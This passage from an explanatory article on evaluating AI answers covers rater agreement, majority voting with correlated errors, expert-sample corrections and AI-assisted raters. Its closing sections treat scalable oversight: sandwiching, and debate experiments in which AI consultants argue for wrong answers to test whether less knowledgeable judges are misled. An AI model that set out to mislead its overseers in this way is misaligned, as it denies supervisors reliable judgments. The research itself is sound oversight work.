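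In a study by Koupaee and colleagues, linguists examined 770 sentences from summaries of meetings and found 131, or 17%, whose accuracy was open to interpretation. About a third of these cases arose from taking information out of context or conflating two things. Another 29% had words or grammar with more than one meaning, and 29% relied on an unstated inference. In an example from the news, a summary has "fishing boat" where the article has "converted trawler", but the boat may or may not still have been used for fishing. When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, AI checkers agreed better with the human verdicts, so some of the checkers' apparent errors had been disputes about wording.

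A separate label for ambiguous cases keeps these disputes out of the error count. The label works best when the rater understands the subject. A pharmacist finds nothing ambiguous about "3A" and "CYP3A4", but a lay rater may. If lay raters use the label often, the cause could be either unclear writing or unfamiliar terms. A project can find out which by showing a sample to an expert.

### Which standard suits which use

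Strict fidelity suits answers that people will act on without further checks, when one wrong detail can do serious harm. A leaflet with nine correct doses and one lethal one is unacceptable, even though 90% of its doses are right. Users can also understand "contains no errors" more easily than a score of 0.8.

The main weakness of requiring every fact to be correct is that longer answers fail more often. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with four claims is free of errors 81% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. A developer comparing a chatbot that gives short answers with one that gives long answers could mistake a difference in length for a difference in accuracy.

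The share of correct claims accounts for length and shows gradual improvement, so it works well for comparing versions of a system. But it gives every claim equal weight, so a system can raise its score by adding claims that are easy to get right. If the chatbot had added four true statements, such as that clarithromycin is an antibiotic, its score would have risen from 25% to 62.5% without correcting any errors.

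Weighting errors avoids this because extra true statements don't raise the score. It is the best choice when some mistakes are much more serious than others and the project can pay people who know which ones are. With lay raters, weighting adds a second source of error, because they may misjudge how much a detail matters as well as whether it is wrong.

A graded match of meaning is enough when the output only has to give someone general guidance, as with the warranty claims, and a competent person will see it before anyone acts on it. It also works better with a badly written reference. The risk is that someone later uses the scores for another purpose. "80% accurate" on the warranty scale means 80% of outputs scored at least 0.8, and an output with minor omissions can reach that score.

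### Recording two scores

A project could avoid choosing between meaning and fidelity by rating them separately. The drug answer would then score 0.8 for meaning and fail on fidelity. A reply that clarithromycin is an antibiotic and simvastatin lowers cholesterol would pass on fidelity because it is entirely true, but score low for meaning because it does not answer the question. With a single rating, the two answers might get similar scores even though they need quite different corrections.

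The physicians' ratings give this approach some indirect support. They agreed most closely on correctness when judging sentences and on relevance when judging whole answers. Bologna and colleagues recommend collecting the two ratings at those levels, but did not test whether two scores lead to better decisions than one.

When meaning and factual accuracy are scored separately, anyone choosing between two systems still has to decide how much weight to give each score, unless one system is better on both. Suppose system A averages 0.9 for meaning and 40% of its answers are free of errors, while system B averages 0.8 and 60% of its answers are error-free. A hospital would probably prefer B, and a company sorting customer messages might prefer A. Separate scores let the person who knows how the output will be used make that decision, instead of the rater or whoever designed the scale.

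A separate fidelity score also doesn't help a lay rater see errors. Suppose 30% of one system's answers and 10% of another's contain an error, and a lay rater catches 40% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The recorded error rates are then 19% and 13%, a gap of six points instead of 20. The two scores may also influence each other when the same person gives both. In Hosking and colleagues' study, irrelevance led crowdworkers to mark more factual errors.

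Different people can give the two scores instead. Lay raters can judge whether an answer addresses the question and makes sense to someone like them, and may do this better than a specialist who fills in gaps without noticing. People who know the field can judge fidelity, at least for the technical terms, numbers and qualifiers that lay raters are most likely to get wrong. This costs less than having experts rate everything, but it works only if meaning can be judged separately from fidelity. It can't be in the case of "reseal" and "replace", because the message depends on the changed word, so a lay rater's score for meaning would be as unreliable as one for fidelity.

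## What agreement and majority votes can and cannot show

When one lay rater's verdict is unreliable, project teams usually hire several raters. They report agreement among the raters as a sign of quality and settle disagreements by majority vote. Both practices work well when the raters' mistakes are unrelated, but badly when the raters lack the same knowledge. For example, few people outside medicine and pharmacy know which enzyme breaks down simvastatin.

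### Raters who make the same mistake

Two lay raters check 100 claims, of which 70 are true, 10 are obviously false and 20 are false but plausible, like the claim about CYP2D6. Both raters pass everything except the 10 obvious errors. They match on every claim, so their kappa is a perfect 1, but each is right on only 80 claims. One of them then studies pharmacology and judges all 100 correctly. The pair now match on 80 claims, and their kappa falls to 0.41. A manager who looked only at kappa would conclude that the training had made the ratings worse.

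Trained raters can also form groups whose members judge cases similarly. *Identifying clusters of raters* looked for such groups among 61 people who diagnosed erosive tooth wear, the loss of tooth surface to acid. One group of 15 averaged 0.90 on an index of accuracy. Another group, of six, averaged 0.74, slightly below the overall average of 0.76. Raters within each group had a common notion of the diagnosis, but that did not show which group was more accurate.

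Agreement with experts is better evidence than agreement among lay raters, but scores can still be heavily biased when agreement with experts is high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if substitute labels match the true ones on a share r of items, a system's score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. At 90% agreement, one system's score could be 10 points too high and another's 10 points too low, so a ranking is safe only if the scores differ by more than 20 points. The bias is largest when all the mistakes run in one direction, as they nearly do when lay raters miss subtle errors but rarely reject a true claim. The paper is mainly about AI judges, but its proof also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

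### When nearly every score is high

Agreement statistics can also be very low when raters give almost identical scores. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a system that answers questions using articles from the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 of its answers from 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | Mean score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the retrieved articles | 4.78 | 0.01 |
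| Relevance of the answer | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Relevance of the retrieved articles | 4.21 | 0.60 |

Alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how much the scores would disagree if someone shuffled them all among the answers. When nearly every score is 5, the shuffled scores still mostly match, so the expected disagreement is tiny and a few stray 4s can produce as much actual disagreement. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the alpha of 0.01 to this ceiling effect and conclude that almost all the answers were well grounded in the articles.

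They go too far in adding that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero. If all three had given each answer the same score, and scores had differed at all between answers, alpha would have been 1. An alpha of 0.01 means that the annotators' scores for the same answer differed about as much as randomly shuffled scores would. The annotators may still have noticed some of the same weak answers, because their average scores correlated at 0.59 with an AI judge's. Alpha also falls when one annotator is simply harsher than the others.

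With so few low scores, a single answer can transform the statistic. Say two raters each fail two answers out of 100:

| Answers that both raters failed | Matching verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 98 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.00 |

One answer can move this number by half its range, so it isn't a sound basis for conclusions about raters. The counts in the first two columns are more useful because they show how little evidence there is.

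High scores don't establish that the answers were good either, because raters who can't recognize errors also give nearly everything a 5. The AI judge's average for faithfulness was 4.82, which supports Hussain and Nielbo's reading, but an AI judge can miss the same errors as people. If hidden test items with known errors also get a 5, the high average is very little evidence that the answers were good.

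### A majority of five

The case for taking a vote rests on a simple calculation. If five raters judge a claim independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so taking the majority vote raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. At p = 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

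If 80% of a project's claims are ordinary and 20% are technical, the two effects partly cancel out:

| Claims | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80%) | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Technical (20%) | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| All | 64% | 73% | 82% |

Overall accuracy rises from 64% to 73% with five raters and to 82% with 25, but the verdicts on technical claims get steadily worse. People running a project that measured only overall accuracy would keep adding raters and become more confident in their mistakes about drugs.

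Raters' accuracy on yes-or-no questions can fall to 40%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, when something misleads most of them in the same direction. For example, the drug label's list of contraindications could mislead most raters about the warning about macrolides.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described conditions under which a majority vote is reliable. His jury theorem, as Kohli (2026) summarizes it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, says that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is better than chance and votes independently. Modern guarantees for crowd labels have similar conditions. For example, the guarantee in *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for building training data from imperfect labels, requires an average accuracy above one half.

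Even when raters are usually right, getting a reliable majority may take more of them than projects usually hire. By the formula, if each rater is right 81% of the time, a majority vote is right 91% of the time with three raters and 95% with five. *As if sand were stone*, a paper on the labels used to build medical AI, uses a more demanding calculation and finds that ten such raters are needed to reach 95%. It calls even that number optimistic, because real majorities are less accurate than predicted when the calculation's assumptions fail.

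### When the votes are not independent

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Five lay raters who type the same claim into the same search engine will often open the same page. Suppose this leads all five to the same verdict on half the claims, and they judge the other half independently. If each rater is right 70% of the time on both halves, the majority is right on 70% of the first half and 84% of the second, or 77% overall.

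A formula from survey sampling converts this loss into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. In the example ρ is 0.5, so five raters are worth 1.7 independent ones. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so no number of such raters could be worth more than two independent ones.

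Kohli applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%.

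Combining AI judges can help even when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Adding a new model family therefore helped more than using a new prompt with an existing family.

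People may be more independent than this. Kohli estimates that ten human raters are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this kind of task. However, the estimate treats raters as interchangeable, and the "correct" answer for each pair was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. It therefore misses errors that most people make, such as misconceptions about drugs that lay raters share.

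### Extra votes where raters disagree

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIVIA+, a collection of 3,224 AI-written answers labeled by combining annotators' votes. The researchers trained 18 fluent English speakers to judge whether each sentence of an answer was faithful to a supplied article, which was sometimes very long. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time.

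That is a real improvement, but smaller than independence would give. If each annotator has a 77% chance of being right on any sentence and there are only two possible labels, two independent annotators who agree are right with probability

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92%

TRIVIA+ had four labels, so two mistaken annotators had more ways to disagree. If their errors were spread evenly over the three wrong labels, the label they agreed on would be right 97% of the time. It was right 89% of the time, which suggests that some sentences led both members of a pair to the same mistake. The 89% also covers only the sentences on which they agreed, which are probably easier than the rest.

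For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues added annotators in steps:

1. Two annotators label each sentence.
2. If they disagree, two more label it.
3. If fewer than three of the four agree, another two label it, for a total of six.

They then removed several weak annotators and had three people label each remaining sample. Each sentence received the majority label, and each answer received the strictest label given to any of its sentences. By this rule, 1,123 of the 3,224 answers (35%) were unfaithful.

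The stepwise method saves money by collecting extra votes only where annotators disagree, so it never rechecks a sentence that misled both of the first two. If the accuracy measured after training carried over, about 11% of the labels accepted at the first step would be wrong.

Under the strictest-label rule, false alarms also add up across sentences. If annotators wrongly fail 3% of faithful sentences, and these errors are independent, they will fail about 14% of faithful five-sentence answers. Where three people had labeled the same case, their agreement was moderate (0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters).

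### Weighting raters by their apparent accuracy

Chen and colleagues used a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to decide which annotators to remove. The method estimates each rater's accuracy without known answers, then gives better raters more weight. Its original purpose was to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

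The Dawid-Skene model treats the true label of each claim as hidden. Each rater m has a table of error rates θₘ, in which θₘ(z | k) is the probability that the rater gives label z when the truth is k. If πₖ is the share of claims whose true label is k, then for a claim on which the raters gave labels z₁, …, z_M,

P(truth is k | labels) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(z₁ | k) × … × θ_M(z_M | k)

The computer usually starts by treating the majority verdicts as true. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with those verdicts, uses the formula to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

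This method can justify overruling a majority. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with true and false claims equally common. If the first rater calls a claim false and the others call it true, the weights are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for false and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for true, so the claim is 80% likely to be false. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that the method outperforms majority voting when raters have different patterns of error.

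The multiplication in the formula is valid only if the raters' errors are independent among true claims and, separately, among false ones. They are not independent in this example, where four lay raters and a pharmacist judge 100 claims. All five correctly judge the 80 ordinary claims, half of which are true. The other 20 claims are technical and false, and the lay raters all accept every one, but the pharmacist rejects them.

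The model starts from the majority vote, so it treats the 20 technical claims as true. It then estimates that the lay raters make no errors and that the pharmacist wrongly rejects a third of true claims. Further rounds do not correct this, because under the model one poor rater is far more likely than four raters independently making the same 20 mistakes. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compares the method to "a popularity contest for labels". A project that used this method to remove weak raters would remove the pharmacist.

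A well-known extension, GLAD, gives each rater an ability α and each claim an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). It can't represent this case either, because the formula gives more than 50% only when α and β have the same sign. If the pharmacist is usually right about both kinds of claim, β has the same sign for both, so lay raters who are usually wrong about technical claims would have to be usually wrong about ordinary ones too.

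In Kohli's tests with AI judges, the Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on one set of sentence pairs (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another task (89.5% against 88.7%). Giving more weight to the judges that matched the correct answers more often barely helped.

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they compare diagnostic tests without a perfect test to check them against. Two tests that measure the same substance in the blood tend to fail on the same patients. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming the tests err independently biases the estimates of accuracy, but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible.

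Statisticians can build shared errors into the model, but the analyst has to know which tests depend on each other, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes. The labels alone often cannot show this. *Latent Class Analysis*, which concerns tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. It proposes getting a reliable verdict on some of the cases, which for a rating project means paying experts to judge a sample.

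### Correcting lay labels with a small expert sample

A modest number of expert verdicts can correct a large number of lay ones. In a hypothetical project, lay raters judge 2,000 claims and pass 90% of them. Experts then judge a random 200 of these claims. On those 200, the lay raters passed 92% and the experts pass 78%, so the lay raters were 14 points too generous. The corrected estimate applies that difference to the full set:

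corrected rate = lay rate on all claims + (expert rate on sample − lay rate on sample)
= 0.90 + 0.78 − 0.92 = 0.76

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many other quantities, with a machine-learning system's predictions in place of the lay labels. The lay labels don't have to be accurate or independent of one another. Lay raters can all share the same misconception, because the expert sample measures its effect directly.

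The standard error is

√(s²(f − y)/n + s²(f)/N)

where f is the lay verdict and y the expert verdict (1 for pass, 0 for fail), s² is the variance of the quantity in brackets, n is the number of claims with both verdicts, and N is the number in the large set. The formula assumes that the two sets are separate. When the experts' claims come from the large set, as they do here, the exact result is slightly different.

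The variance s²(f − y) depends on how often the two groups disagree as well as on their pass rates. If the experts reject 32 claims that the lay raters passed and pass four that the lay raters rejected, the variance is 0.160. The standard error is then √(0.160/200 + 0.09/2,000), or 0.029, and the 95% margin of error is ±5.7 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 70% and 82%.

The experts' 200 verdicts alone would give 78%, with the same margin of 5.7 points, so the 2,000 lay labels add almost no precision. The lay labels do adjust for the sample being slightly easier to pass than the full set (92% against 90%), but they also add noise. Most of the correction from 90% to 76% comes from the experts' verdicts.

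A weighted version does a little better. It multiplies both lay rates by a number λ, where λ = 0 ignores the lay raters and λ = 1 gives the formula above. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, even when the lay ratings are biased. In this example the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 77% and a margin of 5.4 points. The project would get the same precision by having experts judge about 30 more claims. The best λ also has to be estimated from the expert sample, which may be very small, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out.

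Lay labels can save more expert time when they correlate more closely with experts' verdicts on individual claims, as Dorner and colleagues show. They also prove that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging, correcting its labels with expert ones cannot cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Lay raters who know less pharmacology than the chatbot are in much the same position as a judge that is no more accurate than the system it judges.

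The accuracy of the correction depends on how the claims sent to experts are chosen. If the lay raters are 50 points too generous on technical claims and five points too generous on ordinary ones, and a fifth of all claims are technical, they are 14 points too generous on average, as in the example. But if someone picks interesting cases for the experts, and half of them are technical, the measured difference will be about 27.5 points and the estimate will fall to 62.5%. A project can send experts extra technical claims as long as it draws claims of each kind at random, calculates a separate correction for each kind, and weights the two corrections by each kind's share of the full set.

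The lay raters must also judge the sample the same way they judge everything else, without seeing the experts' verdicts. The standard error is valid only if the claims are independent draws. If the 200 claims come from only 50 answers, errors may cluster within answers, and the true margin of error will probably be wider. Drawing whole answers at random and calculating the variation between answers avoids this problem.

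The expert verdicts must be correct too, and in *DeepFact*, specialists accepted many false claims. If the experts here accepted a quarter of false claims and every true one, a corrected rate of 76% would mean only 68% of the claims were true. The margin of error doesn't account for such mistakes, and a larger sample would not correct them.

Comparing two chatbots requires a sample checked by experts for each, because lay raters may be more generous to the one that writes more fluently. The corrected figure is also only an average. A developer can use it to estimate that about 480 of the 2,000 claims are false, but not to identify which ones, and so can't correct the individual labels for use in training.

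## Giving raters help from AI

Correcting lay verdicts with a small expert sample makes the average more accurate but doesn't fix any of the wrong labels. To improve the labels, a project has to make its raters more accurate. An AI assistant can help them by searching for evidence, explaining technical terms or suggesting a verdict, and it costs much less than a pharmacist. The main risk is over-reliance, where raters follow the assistant's verdict when it is wrong and do worse than they would without it.

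### Splitting the work with an AI rater

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help on 1,918 sentences from answers that the Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Crowdworkers, selected for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, researched each sentence online and rated it. One example, meant to be representative, says of phosphorus and nitrogen in lakes that "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Most adults could check that with a search, so the results apply more to everyday facts than to specialist subjects such as enzymes.

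The researchers also built an AI rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. The rater splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for each one, picks out quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence, which tracked accuracy fairly well.

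| Who gave the verdicts | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Single crowdworkers | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unaided crowdworkers on 280 sentences | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with crowdworkers shown evidence on 280 sentences | 91.3% |

An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the crowdworkers' majority, which is still below the AI.

The combined methods did better because the AI was less accurate than people on sentences where its runs disagreed. On 280 sentences, no more than 62% of the runs gave the same verdict. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority verdict of unaided crowdworkers was right on 71.3%. The researchers therefore used people's verdicts for the 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638. They chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result, and acknowledge that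 it may not work as well elsewhere.

This arrangement limits the benefit of having better raters. The published figures imply that the AI made about 125 errors on the 1,638 sentences it rated alone, about three quarters of all the errors. Even perfect verdicts from people on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only from 91.3% to 93.5%. If nearly every run of the AI accepted the false claim that clarithromycin inhibits CYP2D6, no person would see it.

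### Evidence, verdicts and over-reliance

Jain and colleagues divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72 people each to find out which kind of help worked best. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the AI rater's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 difficult sentences for five of the groups.

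| Help shown | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

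The 45% is inferred from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did about 15 points better than without help when the AI was right, and about 16 points worse when it was wrong. This isn't visible in their overall average, which was only slightly higher than without help. Raters also did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, or the reasoning without any verdicts, the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

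Selected quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, and they didn't make raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. This is probably because the AI can find a useful passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the passage can draw a better one. In the drug example, a quotation from the label naming CYP3A4 would let a lay rater correct the enzyme. But a quotation from the label's list of contraindications would probably lead the same rater to accept the warning about all macrolides, because the rater would still have to interpret the list.

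The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The drop in accuracy with reasoning and verdicts had a p-value below 0.001, while the gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023. The study compared nine groups with one unaided group, so even if no form of help made any difference, at least one comparison would have a p-value of 0.023 or lower about one time in five.

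Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI. In a further test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Those shown the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Every form of help also made raters slower, and those given only search results took the longest.

The debate version may have failed because it was a poor debate. The AI had no training in arguing for both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version. Jain and colleagues suggest that many people may have ignored the debate.

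### When raters gain practice

The benefit of quotations disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with more practiced raters. By then, many people in the pool had taken part in earlier rounds or done fact-checking for other teams. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult ones they scored 74.1%, and quotations made no detectable difference. Raters shown everything, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than with no help.

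Jain and colleagues conclude that the best kind of help changes as raters improve. This is plausible, since practiced raters may already find the pages the assistant would have supplied. But the original gain may also have been partly luck, and the results of the later round are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Practice also makes the 91.3% figure hard to interpret. It comes from a round open to everyone who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% for unaided raters comes from the first round. When the researchers later tested both methods at the same time, the combined system scored 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Most of the two-point gain could therefore have come from the raters' experience. Both later scores were still higher than the AI's 87.7%, so sending difficult sentences to people helped whether or not they had an assistant.

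### Who supplied the correct answers

All of these scores depend on gold labels from another group of raters. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority verdict was treated as the correct answer. Jain and colleagues do not describe these raters as specialists in the sentences' subjects. The researchers looked through some of the labels and found them "very accurate", but they give no error rate.

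Errors in the gold labels could change the main comparison. On the 280 difficult sentences, the crowdworkers' majority beat the AI by 10.8 percentage points, or about 30 sentences. If a gold label is wrong and the crowd made the same mistake but the AI did not, correcting the label gives the crowd one fewer right answer and the AI one more. Fifteen such sentences, about 5% of the 280, would erase the crowd's advantage. Shared mistakes are quite possible because the crowdworkers and the fact-checkers were both people searching the web outside their own fields. The AI may also have been uncertain about these sentences because the evidence was confusing for everyone.

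The scoring rules also affected the crowdworkers' results. A rating of "can't confidently assess" counted as an error, even though it may be the most accurate answer a lay rater can give. If a rater cannot judge 20 of 100 sentences, saying so gets none of them right, while tossing a coin gets about ten right. The AI rater always chose "accurate" or "inaccurate" on this set, so it was never marked wrong for this reason. "Unsupported" counted as "inaccurate", so a rater who searched for a true sentence and found nothing was also marked wrong. The paper does not report how often either of these happened, so the gap between people and the AI may partly reflect how willing each was to guess.

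### Sandwiching

A better test would have people who know the subject decide who was right. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a test of this kind, called "sandwiching", in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The first group tries to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who then grade the result.

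The design imitates a future in which AI systems know more than anyone supervising them. The less capable group represents all of humanity, and researchers use the experts to check whether the group's methods worked. In the drug example, lay people would use a chatbot to judge claims about statins, and pharmacists would then check their verdicts.

One reader of Cotra's post objected that people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. A business owner who knows no law can hire a lawyer to write a contract, but will usually get a worse one than an owner who is also a legal expert. The comparison suggests that people who get help from someone more knowledgeable still need to know what to ask for.

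Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave people multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words. On these, a five-minute limit left people too little time to read the whole story, but the chatbot had the story's text.

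| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Weighted vote of four people with chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimated expert score | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot did alone. They learned to ask it for separate facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation so that it would evaluate each option afresh. On the reading test, many people asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked it up in the story.

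The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which methods worked. A lay rater judging claims about drugs rarely gets that feedback, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that having it removes much of the difficulty. The experiment also used published answers in place of expert graders. The researchers excluded one person from each group of five for doing too well alone, which made it harder to see cases in which the chatbot failed to help.

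The chatbot also made people too confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but was right on 81% of those. It made about 16 errors on them, where a well-calibrated group would have made about one. Participants sometimes accepted a false statement because it sounded plausible and they did not know enough to question it.

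### Debate and written critiques

An assistant that gives only one side can mislead a rater who cannot check it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Each system can help its own case by exposing the other's mistakes. The method favors the truth if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

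Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using difficult questions about science fiction stories. Judges chose between two answers without reading the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, or "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

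| Advisers | Judge's accuracy with debate | Judge's accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, many of them competitive debaters | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human advisers, debate helped because an opponent could point out what the other side had left out. In about half of the cases where a single human adviser led the judge to the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges at the time. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one, so they needed an opponent less.

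In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected AI arguments for how well they convinced a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. In one comparison, a judge who couldn't read the text was 75.6% accurate with debate, compared with 92.5% for a judge who could read it.

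Written critiques are simpler, because the rater sees only a list of possible faults in an answer. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues as earlier evidence that language models can help people with difficult tasks. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in 2024, was built to find bugs. Jain and colleagues report that it did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention that more thorough critics tend to invent problems more often.

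Critiques could be especially useful for catching omissions, which readers tend to miss. A critique that mentioned azithromycin would give a lay rater a reason to look for an exception to the macrolide warning. But the same rater might accept an invented objection to the true sentence about simvastatin levels. Raters can benefit from a more thorough critic only if they can reject its false alarms.

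### Newer tests without a hidden text

Later experiments tested debate on subjects where judges lacked knowledge of the world, and found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with one AI adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people without expertise in the topics they judged. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued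 for each statement, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single adviser. The debate group's gain was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages match 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it, which gives the final score a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%. The group also happened to start below 50%, so if some people were guessing, their scores would tend to rise toward 50% on a second attempt.

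Two other groups read debates before discussing them, and including their results gives a steadier estimate. When the published percentages for all three groups (about 324 people) are combined, accuracy rises from 48.5% to 58.6%. A ten-point gain is useful, but these raters would still be wrong about two times in five. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

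Taking a vote after the debate also helped. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate before the vote did not improve accuracy further. Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others.

### Is a hidden text a fair stand-in for missing expertise?

The results look much better when experimenters withhold a text from judges than when the judges lack knowledge. A reader of Cotra's post suggested creating non-experts in a similar way, by giving people who could do a task too little time or hiding some of the facts from them. It is unclear whether a method that helps those people would also help a lay rater with a drug label.

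The two tasks in Bowman and colleagues' study allow a rough comparison, since people used the same chatbot for both. On the reading questions they lacked time to read the text, and on the exam questions they often lacked knowledge. One way to compare them is to ask how much of the gap between unaided people and experts the chatbot closed:

share of gap closed = (score with chatbot − score alone) / (expert score − score alone)

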